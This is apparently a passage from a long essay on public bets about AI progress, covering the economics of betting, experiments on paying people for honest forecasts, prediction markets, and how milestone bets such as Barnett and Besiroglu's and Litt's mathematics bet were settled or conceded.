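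Cowen fears that a duty to bet "would become a tax upon ideas", as Caplan quotes him. His concern is the effect on discussion rather than on the person challenged. Caplan's defence is that people can always back down when criticised, but this assumes that their ideas are precise enough to criticise. One of his readers on Econlib drew on the philosophy of science to argue that new ideas often aren't. The reader said that early in a field's development its concepts are vague and some have no names, so people working in it can't write the kind of statement that a bet needs. He had a theory of his own from which he couldn't derive a prediction to bet on.

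In 2015, for example, someone might have had the valuable hunch that simply making neural networks larger would produce surprising abilities, without being able to say which abilities or when. If she had refused to bet, that wouldn't have shown that she didn't believe it.

### The opponent who says yes

Even someone who enjoys betting, trusts her opponent and has a precise claim may have good reason to refuse a bet, because the opponent's willingness to take it is evidence that she is wrong.

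Suppose a blogger thinks an AI milestone has a 10% chance of happening this year, and offers to bet $4,000 against $1,000 that it won't. At 10%, she expects to gain 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = $500. But anyone online can accept the bet, including people at the company training the model. If the model is on course to reach the milestone, one of them will certainly accept the bet. If it isn't, suppose there is a 30% chance that an uninformed enthusiast accepts.

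The chance that someone accepts is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, which includes the 10% chance that the milestone is coming. If someone accepts, the probability of the milestone is therefore 10/37, or about 27%, and the blogger's expected loss is about $350. Her original estimate was sound, but she ignored who would want to take the other side.

Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers face it when the people most eager to buy a policy are those who know they are likely to claim. A bettor can reduce the risk by choosing her opponent, as deBoer did when he addressed his offer to Alexander by name.

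The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey took this reasoning further in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), with a result usually called the no-trade theorem. In a simple case, an engineer and an economist both start out thinking that a new model has a 50% chance of reaching a certain score by December. Each then sees the result of a separate private test that is right 80% of the time. The engineer's test goes well, so she now thinks the chance is 80%. The economist's goes badly, so he thinks it is 20%. An even-money bet of $100 now seems worth $60 to each of them.

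Before she agrees, the engineer should ask why the economist is willing to bet. He would bet against the model only if his test had gone badly. One good test and one bad test of equal quality cancel out, so her estimate goes back to 50% and she expects to gain nothing from the bet. The economist can infer from her willingness to bet that her test went well, so his estimate becomes 50% too.

Changing the odds doesn't help. If she staked $40 against his $60, then at a probability of 50% she would gain $10 on average and he would lose $10, so he would decline.

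Milgrom and Stokey proved this for much more general kinds of trade. Suppose people start with the same probabilities, reason correctly from what they learn, and can gain from trading only by knowing more than the other side. Suppose also that everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge, meaning that they all know about it, know that the others know, and so on. Then nobody can expect to gain from trading, and anyone who dislikes risk will refuse.

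People bet on AI anyway, so at least one of these conditions fails. Some bettors are hedging, but more often, I suspect, the two sides started with different probabilities.

Moll and MacAskill can read the same papers and growth statistics, but they disagree about how much weight to give two centuries of steady growth. When an opponent has published his reasons, as deBoer did, his willingness to bet adds little information. An offer from a stranger who might work at an AI company deserves more suspicion.

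Caplan says that his long winning record shows superior judgement, and that people who won't bet with him are bluffing. The theorem implies that the first claim weakens the second, because the better his record is, the more reason a sincere person has to think she has missed something when he offers her a bet.

Caplan could fairly reply that if his offer is evidence that a pundit is wrong, she should lower her stated probability, not just refuse the bet. If she was 95% sure before the offer and refuses because Caplan usually wins, she can't keep telling her readers that she is 95% sure.

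## Whether money at stake makes forecasts more honest or more accurate

A forecast can be dishonest, as when a pundit says 95% but believes 70%, or inaccurate, as when she sincerely believes 95% but the evidence supports 70%. Advocates of betting hope that money will fix both problems. Researchers have mostly tested its effects on each separately, in experiments with survey respondents, students and football fans, hardly any of whom were forecasting AI.

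### Paying partisans for correct answers

By 1988, after eight years of Ronald Reagan, American unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. Over 80% of strong Republicans said in a national survey that it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) examines whether people who give such answers believe them or are showing support for their party.

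In 2004, researchers asked 618 Americans five questions about the economy, such as the unemployment rate, and offered some of them $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, they surveyed 1,511 more, raising the payment to $2 and adding a group that got no money but read a message saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it hard to look up answers. George W. Bush was president during both surveys, so Republicans could usually make their party look better by understating economic problems, and Democrats by overstating them.

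Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in the flattering direction minus the share wrong in the other direction. Bias was 11.5 points without payment (39.6% − 28.1%) and 6.1 points with it (34.8% − 28.7%), so a dollar or two per question removed almost half of the bias.

The message reduced bias about as much as payment did. In the 2008 survey, bias was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. These estimates are too imprecise to show which worked better, but they give no evidence that payment was needed to get franker answers.

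Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments with different questions and samples. Paying for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, according to Prior and colleagues, and the gap shrank further when people could also earn money by answering "don't know". To see why, suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 40 cents (sums invented for illustration). Someone who gives his best guess a 30% chance of being right expects 30 cents from guessing, so he does better by admitting he doesn't know. Without that payment he will guess, and his guess will probably favor his party.

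Prior and colleagues allow that the money may have brought out beliefs people had been hiding or made them think harder. Payment raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%. The incentives worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics, who were the most biased without them. It would be odd for the best-informed respondents to be the most confused about unemployment, so some of them probably knew more than their unpaid answers showed.

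The message is harder to explain that way. It barely changed the share of correct answers, at 33.5% against 33.2%, but unflattering mistakes rose from 28.4% to 31.6%. The differences are small and may be partly noise, but some people seem to have swapped a guess that favoured their party for one that didn't, which would make their answers less biased but no more accurate.

These questions all had answers that somebody could have known, but incentives also seem to work on expectations about the future. In one recent experiment, they reduced the partisan gap in expected inflation by about 70%. Well-known AI enthusiasts and sceptics are in some ways like partisans, because they have a side to support and an audience that expects them to support it. An interviewer who wants a frank estimate from one of them could first ask for it and explain why accuracy matters, before offering money.

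### A payment rule that made answers worse

Payment can also backfire, even when the payment rule is mathematically sound. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular version of the Brier score that pays people in chances of winning a prize. A participant who states a probability has a chance of winning $8 equal to one minus her Brier score. Honesty gives her the best chance of winning, and because she either wins the $8 or doesn't, a dislike of risk gives her no reason to misstate her belief.

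The participants were students in Pittsburgh, about 60 in each group. They looked at a red urn and a blue urn and read the probability that the computer would pick the red one, such as 80%. Then they had to say how likely red was, with the right answer shown on the screen.

One group was told only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, and they gave the wrong number 21.7% of the time. Another group also saw how each possible answer would change their chances, and they were wrong 41.5% of the time. The gap was wider when the true figure was not 50%, with error rates of 20.3% and 52.8%, and the second group's wrong answers tended to be too close to 50%.

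The payoffs show what tempted them. If the chance of red is 80%, these are some of the options:

| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Saying 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning in the unlucky case from 36% to 51%. That looks attractive to anyone who doesn't work out the overall chance, which the students had to do for themselves. One student wrote that 50–50 paid out 75% of the time whichever urn came up, and mostly gave that answer. A third group, which got a calculator that worked out the overall chance, had an error rate of 32.5%, lower than the group shown only the payoffs but higher than the group shown no numbers.

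Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the drift towards the middle. Their reanalysis supports the calculations but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

The distortion is large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the payoffs, as in the original, but the difference disappeared when participants saw them.

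The Brier score allows the largest relative distortions when probabilities are small, because misstating a belief by ten points adds the same expected penalty whatever the belief is. A forecaster who believes that some AI disaster has a 1% chance can say 11%, which makes it seem eleven times as likely, and the added penalty is the same as for someone who believes 80% and says 70%.

Paying people still seems to work if researchers tell them that honesty is their best policy and leave out the details of the payoffs. Danz and colleagues used the same payment rule for the students who saw the payoffs and the students who didn't, and they cite earlier experiments in which rules that reward honesty did better than unpaid questions. But two people negotiating a bet have to look at exactly what they would win and lose in each outcome, which is what led the students to misreport their beliefs.

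### Real money and play money

In 2003 Emile Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, a prediction market where people traded with play money. The economist Justin Wolfers believed markets needed real money to forecast well, so Servan-Schreiber offered to bet him a good bottle of wine that they didn't. They then designed a test together.

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared NewsFutures, a play-money market, with TradeSports, a real-money market, on 208 American football games. A contract paid 100 if a team won, and the study used its last price before noon on game day. One measure of error was the losing team's price, which would have been zero in a perfect market. It averaged 43.9 on TradeSports and 43.6 on NewsFutures. The standard error of the difference was 1.6, so the gap was too small to show that either market was more accurate.

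The team also entered both markets in a contest where 1,947 people stated probabilities for the same games. Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that the play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders a reason to do research, but it also gives the most influence to those with the most to spend, who may have inherited their money. On NewsFutures, everyone started with the same small allowance and could only increase it by predicting correctly. Some traders had built up 20,000 times that allowance, so those with the best records moved prices the most.

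The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the richest play-money traders could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The experiment therefore compared the fear of losing one's own money with the hope of a prize and some prestige.

Football was also an easy test for forecasters with no real money at stake, because most of what anyone can know about a game is in the newspapers and the rest is luck. The average prediction in the contest had an error of 44.3, so real money, play money and no money came within 0.7 points of each other. Real money might help more where forecasters have to search for information, and a later statistical comparison found real-money markets significantly more accurate on events outside sport.

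Servan-Schreiber reports the opposite for four political surprises of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. His current play-money market, Hypermind, was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, which both use real money. But four events are a very small sample, and he makes his living from markets like Hypermind. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* also points out that traders on any two platforms may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the kind of money they use.

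The evidence conflicts, and it doesn't support the claim that forecasts are worthless unless money is at stake. Hundreds of football fans who stood to lose nothing made forecasts whose average was almost as accurate as the market's.

### Markets and polls

In theory, a prediction market should never do worse than a poll. If a poll had the better record, traders could buy whenever the poll was above the market and sell whenever it was below, which would push the price towards the poll's figure. *Prediction Without Markets* describes this argument and then measures how much better markets are in practice. On professional football, the Las Vegas betting market was 3% more accurate than a simple statistical model and 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts. These margins are so small that someone choosing among these methods might reasonably pick whichever was cheapest to run.

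The largest test on world politics came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored in the early 2010s. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a prediction poll, then compared the two groups' forecasts of 261 events. The market's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities.

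But a plain average wastes information, so the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. They then moved the combined figure away from 50%, because groups whose members each hold only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. After these adjustments, polls of people working in teams beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time, as most disputes about AI do.

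The experiment compared two ways of collecting opinions. Neither group risked its own savings, so the results can't show what real money would have added to either method.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana and colleagues (2019) had people trade on political events and asked them before each trade how likely the event was. When suitably combined, these estimates were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Combining the estimates with prices was more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders evidently had information that their trades did not reflect.

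Like a bet, a trade doesn't show exactly how likely the trader thinks an event is. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 45% likely and one who thinks it is 95% likely may both buy ten contracts.

### Bettors who expect to break even

If losing money taught people to forecast well, frequent gamblers should predict their own results accurately. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, studied 444 Americans who often bet on sports. The participants linked their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers saw their actual bets. Three times over two months, participants also said how much they expected to win or lose per $100 in the next 30 days.

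On average, the sports bettors expected to break even, but they lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet, close to the average of 9 cents that American sportsbooks kept in 2023. They behaved as if the bookmaker took no cut, even though they were predicting their own results, bet their own money, and did so every week.

The bettors varied a lot around the average, with 9% too pessimistic and 10% too optimistic by more than 20 cents on the dollar. Those who bet on parlays, which pay only if several things all happen, were much more overoptimistic than the rest. Parlays are easy to overrate because each part looks likely by itself. DeBoer's offer to Alexander, which had 17 conditions, was in effect a parlay on a normal economy.

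The bettors recalled their past returns about correctly on average and were wrong only about the future, so bad memory doesn't explain their optimism. Showing some of them a summary of their actual wins and losses, a remedy that sportsbooks favour, made no difference to their predictions. They seem to have known that they had been losing but expected to do better the next month.

This counts against the view that losing bets disciplines the loser, and slightly against the case for scoring forecasts. A record of past errors lets readers discount a forecaster's predictions, but it won't necessarily change her mind.

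Sports bettors may not be a fair comparison for economists and philosophers. Over 80% of the participants agreed that betting makes games more enjoyable to watch, and people who bet for fun don't need to know exactly how much it costs them. But people who bet on AI can enjoy it too, and very few have placed enough bets to know their usual return.

### Real-money markets on AI

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest prediction markets, let people bet real money on AI. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, the technology news site The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a single week. Private bets involve far less money. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing during the following year that it had developed AGI, while Manifold's traders, who use play money, gave about even odds that AGI would arrive before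 or after 2036.

A contract's price concerns only the event its rules describe. The price of a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI depends as much on what the company will choose to say as on what its systems can do. Traders can also bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date. That contract is settled by one leaderboard's ranking on that date, so a rival's launch the next morning doesn't affect the result.

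Prices for distant dates can also misstate what traders believe, because traders usually pay when they buy and lose the interest they could have earned while waiting. Suppose a contract on an AGI announcement within a year costs 12 cents, and a sceptic can bet against it by paying 88 cents to receive $1 if there is no announcement. In a savings account at 4%, her 88 cents would grow to 91.5 cents. The bet is therefore worth making only if she thinks the chance of no announcement is above 91.5%, or equivalently that the chance of an announcement is below 8.5%. If she puts the chance of an announcement at 10%, she thinks the price is too high but has no financial reason to bet against it.

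Over five years, the 88 cents would grow with interest to $1.07, more than the contract can pay. Even someone certain that no announcement would come therefore has no financial reason to correct the price. The enthusiast on the other side ties up only 12 cents, so the lost interest is small. As a result, prices of contracts on unlikely, distant events tend to stay too high.

Over ten years, lost interest would deter many traders even from a contract priced at 50 cents. A savings account could turn 50 cents into 74 in that time, so a trader on either side would need to be at least 74% sure of winning to do as well. Anyone who put the probability between 26% and 74% would stay out, and those are the people whose views one would most like to have on whether AGI will arrive before 2036.

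A market can fix most of this by paying interest on traders' deposits, and a private bet can avoid it altogether. Moll and MacAskill, for example, have deposited nothing, so both can keep their stakes invested until the bet settles.

### Traders who already know the answer

Some traders on the same two sites may not need to forecast at all. According to The Information, companies have been scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. The companies evidently take the danger seriously, but outsiders can't easily find out how much their staff have traded.

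Suppose an employee knows that a new model will launch on Thursday, and a contract on a launch this week costs 30 cents. She can make a large profit by buying until the price reaches 95 cents, and her trades give the public accurate information a few days early. The market has worked as Hanson hoped if we judge it only by the accuracy of its price.

When an insider buys contracts at 30 cents and wins, whoever sold them loses. Suppose a professional trader offers to buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if a launch happens, and she initially thinks it is 50% likely. Half of her customers are insiders, who always trade in the right direction, and the other half buy and sell at random. If the launch is coming, 75 out of 100 customers will want to buy: all 50 insiders and 25 of the others. If it isn't, only 25 will. An order to buy therefore means that a launch is 75% likely, so she would lose money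 on average if she sold for less than 75 cents. By the same reasoning, she would lose money on average if she paid a seller more than 25 cents.

If insiders made up only a tenth of her customers, the two prices would be 55 and 45 cents. An outside researcher who has studied the company's hiring, chip orders and past launches, and thinks the chance is 60%, would buy at 55 cents. At 75 cents the researcher wouldn't trade, so the price wouldn't reflect what she knows. This is the same adverse selection that made the blogger's open offer so risky, and it arises with every trade. As outsiders leave, the price comes to depend on whether an insider happens to know the answer and is willing to risk trading on it.

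Insiders can make prices more accurate only by trading on what they already know. An employee at an AI company may know next week's launch date or last night's benchmark score, but nobody there knows whether American output per person will jump 15% in a year before 2034. Insider trading therefore improves prices most on questions that will soon be settled, and very little on the long-term disagreements behind most public bets on AI.

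Real money also gives people a reason to tamper with the outcome. Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals around Kalshi and Polymarket, along with suspected insider trading on military operations and threats to journalists. Delaying an AI launch by a day would take less effort than some of these. He calls play-money markets and polls immune to such fraud. That may be too strong, since they still offer prizes, but few people would risk a career at an AI company for a share of the $5,000 a year that Hypermind pays to all its winners combined.

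### From a football season to a single bet

The experiments don't justify treating the 20% threshold in the August growth bet as if it were as reliable as a market price. Much of the accuracy of markets and polls comes from combining many views, which a private bet doesn't do. A football price on NewsFutures came from about 100 traders, and anyone who thought it was wrong could move it by trading. The 4:1 odds in the growth bet came from five people, and an outsider who thinks 20% is absurd can't change them.

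Such a bet also offers little practice. The football traders saw 208 results in 14 weeks, while Moll and MacAskill will see one, perhaps as late as 2034. By then, both may have forgotten some of their reasons for making the bet. The regular sports bettors had far more feedback and were still too optimistic.

The findings on honesty are harder to apply to public bets. The survey respondents were anonymous, stood to gain a few dollars, and gave answers that researchers could check at once. Public bettors risk thousands, which should discourage them from cheering for their side. But they also bet under their own names in front of readers who have taken sides, which gives them more reason to cheer, and the approval comes years before any loss. I know of no experiment that sets a large, distant loss against immediate approval from an audience, so I don't know which has the stronger influence.

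The simplest methods probably carry over best to public bets. Before two people negotiate odds, a friend could ask each of them to write down a probability and tell them, as Prior and colleagues told their respondents, that getting it right really matters. The order matters because people who have already seen what each answer pays may move their answers towards the middle, as the students in Pittsburgh did. Both could then publish their probabilities with the terms of the bet, as Remmelt and Abramovitch did.

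## Whether bets on AI milestones tested the disputed claims

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes grew to £1,250. In 1978 Levy won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program of the time, by 3½ points to 1½.

This bet was a good test because the two sides made opposite predictions about the result that would decide it. It didn't show that computers would stay weaker than Levy for long. He said afterwards that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968, and in 1989 another program, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0.

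Most later bets on AI use a milestone as a proxy for a larger claim, such as that AI will soon transform the world. Reaching the milestone supports one side of the dispute only if that side had given it a clearly higher probability. If people who expect a transformation soon think a benchmark score is 90% likely to be reached, and people who don't expect one think it is 80% likely, reaching that score is hardly evidence for either view.

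### Seven milestones against short timelines

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied that this was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

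- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10^30 calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
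- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, at close to human speed and without breaking any.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a forum member, bet $500 against $500 that at least two of the seven would happen before 2026, so his break-even probability was 50%. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 that at least two would happen before 2030, so his was 75%.

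Commenters soon noticed that the post's author could refuse the bet at those odds without contradicting the post. Someone could believe there was a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years and still think two milestones by 2030 were less than 75% likely.

Barnett put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but took it because the odds were good. With a 60% chance of losing, for example, he would still expect to gain 0.4 × 1,500 − 0.6 × 500 = $300. Since he already gave a loss more than 50%, and a believer in short timelines could give it at most 100%, a loss could favour the believer's view over his by a factor of two at most. A reader who had been undecided between the two views should have ended up no more than two-thirds confident in the believer's.

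The list also gave Barnett and Besiroglu many ways to lose, much as deBoer's conditions did for him. If each milestone had only a 25% chance of happening before 2026, and the milestones were independent, at least two would happen about 56% of the time, so an even-money bet against that would lose money on average. The probability would be lower if the milestones tended to happen together.

Barnett began to change his mind within months. After a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH, he downloaded the problems and found that a large share were routine, some so simple that the calculation website Wolfram Alpha could solve them. The previous record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, so it was weaker evidence of difficulty than it had seemed. Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one, so he expected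 to break even on both.

By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose, and on 16 March 2023 he conceded. His review of the milestones is harsh:

- On MMLU, guessing at random scores 25%, so 80% wouldn't show great competence, and the existing trend pointed above 90% within a few years.
- Computing power for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would easily meet the spending milestone.
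- About 80% of the MATH problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition.
- DeepMind had found that programs could pass all the APPS tests without being correct.
- The olympiad was probably easier than he had assumed from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a former contestant.
- Many people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla milestone was closer to ordinary human driving than he had realised.

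Only the dishwashing robot still seemed to him a sound choice.

Early in 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet. Barnett had commented there that they would lose unless something weird happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. A technicality like that could have kept him from losing, because the terms required more than 80% on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released two days before he conceded, averaged 86.4% overall. AI systems reached olympiad gold in July 2025, and by then several were scoring above 90% on a widely used sample of 500 MATH problems.

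After losing, Barnett still disagreed with the view he had bet against. He told a commenter that his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. The second date was still much later because he thought regulation or war could cause long delays. The commenter thought that conceding early should have persuaded Barnett that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029. But Barnett had always thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy, and none of the milestones measured that gap.

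### A paper good enough for the Annals

Besiroglu conceded the 2022 bet on 23 December 2023. In March 2025 he made another public bet, this time on faster progress. He co-founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI systems. His opponent was Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had been making fun of AI hype on X. Litt thought AI would do high-quality mathematical research "probably in the next couple of decades", and Besiroglu thought it would come sooner.

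*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms of a bet between Besiroglu and Litt. By March 2030, AI would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those that the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025. It would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge. He staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the break-even probability was 25%.

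Litt said in the comments that AI would need to do this repeatedly, though he would probably count a single achievement as large as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He called the bet a proxy for whether the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians" in research.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) says that at the end of 2025 AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In February Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his explanation that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, though this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. Forecasters rarely admit this kind of error, and scoring his statements would not have revealed it, because someone can make cautious, defensible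 statements in a tone that leads readers to expect much less progress.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing, far below the $100,000 the bet allowed for one paper. An OpenAI researcher said Astra also failed to solve some problems, and the estimate probably leaves out the cost of those attempts.

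Litt conceded within days, although nobody had met the terms. The Annals had not accepted any AI-written paper. Most of the ten results were in fields other than number theory, such as group theory and combinatorics, and people had helped the model turn its arguments into manuscripts. Litt said the event still hadn't happened but that he expected it very soon.

In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the professor explains that he had wrongly expected AI to progress more slowly and to do mathematics in a more human way. A person who knew everything the models knew in 2025 would almost certainly have been doing excellent research, so he inferred that the models lacked some important abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and did not need others because their superhuman strengths made up for them.

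Litt had also assumed that an AI system able to write one Annals paper could write any of them, but he says the models' best work covers only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. The bet was therefore a poor proxy for the question he cared about, because AI could meet the criterion by doing brilliant work in a few areas without outperforming top mathematicians across the subject. Litt was wrong about how soon AI would do excellent mathematics, but his concession doesn't settle how AI compares with human mathematicians.

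Three months later, the exception he had made for the Riemann hypothesis nearly applied. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed the check. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

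If the bet had still been open, the two men could have argued about the word "autonomously". Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas and found the right setting for them, after which Claude far outpaced him. A strict judge would say an expert had guided the AI. Litt had promised to lean towards Besiroglu in unclear cases, so he might have paid anyway.

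### Paying before the deadline

A bettor who cares only about money should never concede early. Suppose Litt thought in August 2026 that he still had a 5% chance of winning. His expected loss from waiting would be 0.95 × 750 − 0.05 × 250 = $700, which is $50 less than he lost by paying at once. In general, conceding costs a bettor, on average, the chance of winning multiplied by the sum of both stakes. Litt could also have kept the $750 in a savings account until 2030 and earned more than $100 in interest.

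An early concession is good evidence that a bettor has changed his mind, but not conceding is very weak evidence that he still holds his original view. Barnett and Besiroglu had made the same bets on the same terms, but Besiroglu conceded nine months after Barnett. He may have been more hopeful than Barnett, or in less of a hurry.

Barnett said he wanted to settle the matter, and that any win would probably be on a technicality and so wouldn't be interesting. One of the winners took the money but offered to return it if events unexpectedly went Barnett's way. The offer was sensible, because someone who concedes a bet early is only predicting how it will end. People who read in August 2026 that Litt had "lost" could easily have thought that the Annals was already publishing many papers written by AI.

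People who concede a bet can also explain why they were wrong. If Barnett and Litt had both waited for their deadlines, the public would have seen only two sceptics paying two optimists. Their explanations show that they made different mistakes. Barnett mostly misjudged the tests, which were easier than he had thought when he put them on his list. Litt had a fair idea of how good an Annals paper is, but was wrong about what a machine would need to write one. Someone trying to predict AI progress should learn from these mistakes to check benchmarks and to be careful about reasoning from human abilities.

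People may also concede bets publicly partly because doing so earns praise. Litt lost $750 but gained a reputation for honesty, which is very useful to someone who comments on AI. With $100,000 at stake, even a very honest person might wait to concede.

### Tests that don't match the claim

Other bets have used tests that were too easy. In 2022 Alexander bet Vitor, one of his readers, $100 that by June 2025 AI could draw scenes with several specified parts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. Image models at the time tended to misplace the key or leave it out. Alexander thought larger models would fix this, while Vitor suspected that the models did not really understand how the parts of a scene fit together.

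They agreed on five descriptions, with ten pictures for each. AI would pass if, for at least three of the descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Suppose a model gets each picture right only 10% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and its chance of doing this for at least three of the five descriptions is about 77%. A model that gets most pictures wrong would therefore usually pass, which makes it hard to argue that passing shows understanding.

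Three months into the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen model. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the descriptions with robots. Vitor and other readers objected to this and to some details of the pictures, and Alexander withdrew his claim. He declared victory again in July 2025, with much better pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. These did not show that size alone had solved the problem, since GPT-4o creates images by a different method from OpenAI's earlier image models.

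Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad gave mixed results on another dispute. Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer, thinks AI capabilities could jump suddenly, while Christiano expects smoother progress. In early 2022 they recorded their forecasts without staking money. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, which he specified in advance would usually be problem 6.

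AI won gold in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems, as The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports. But all the models failed on problem 6, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Yudkowsky had the better forecast for the medal, while Christiano's low estimate for the hardest problem held up.

Even the gold medal is weak evidence about sudden jumps. If gold had a 16% chance on Yudkowsky's view and an 8% chance on Christiano's, someone who had found the two views equally plausible should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two-thirds. That assumes the percentages followed from their views about jumps. Christiano could have underestimated AI's mathematical ability and still been right that progress is smooth.

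Caplan's bet with Barnett that AI would still not be able to earn top grades on his economics exams by 2029 has a similar weakness. A student who earns an A has usually learned to think like an economist, but the same grade may mean less for a system trained on most of what economists have published. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on one of Caplan's exams, and he then made the bet. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on a new exam. Manifold traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning in early 2025, and he has said he will probably lose.

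Some bets set a test that is harder to meet than the disputed claim. In 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet the blogger Jeff Atwood $10,000 that fully self-driving cars would be commercially available in major cities by 2030. The terms require "Level 5", the engineering standard for a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Passengers in several American cities can already order a taxi with no driver, but these cars operate only within set areas, so they don't count. If self-driving cars are still limited to set areas in 2030, Carmack will lose, even though millions of people may have travelled in them.

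Length can make a test harder too. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which, by the end of 2029. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and each interview in the Kapor–Kurzweil test will last two hours. In the Manifold list, traders gave a 64% chance that AI would pass this longer version by the deadline.

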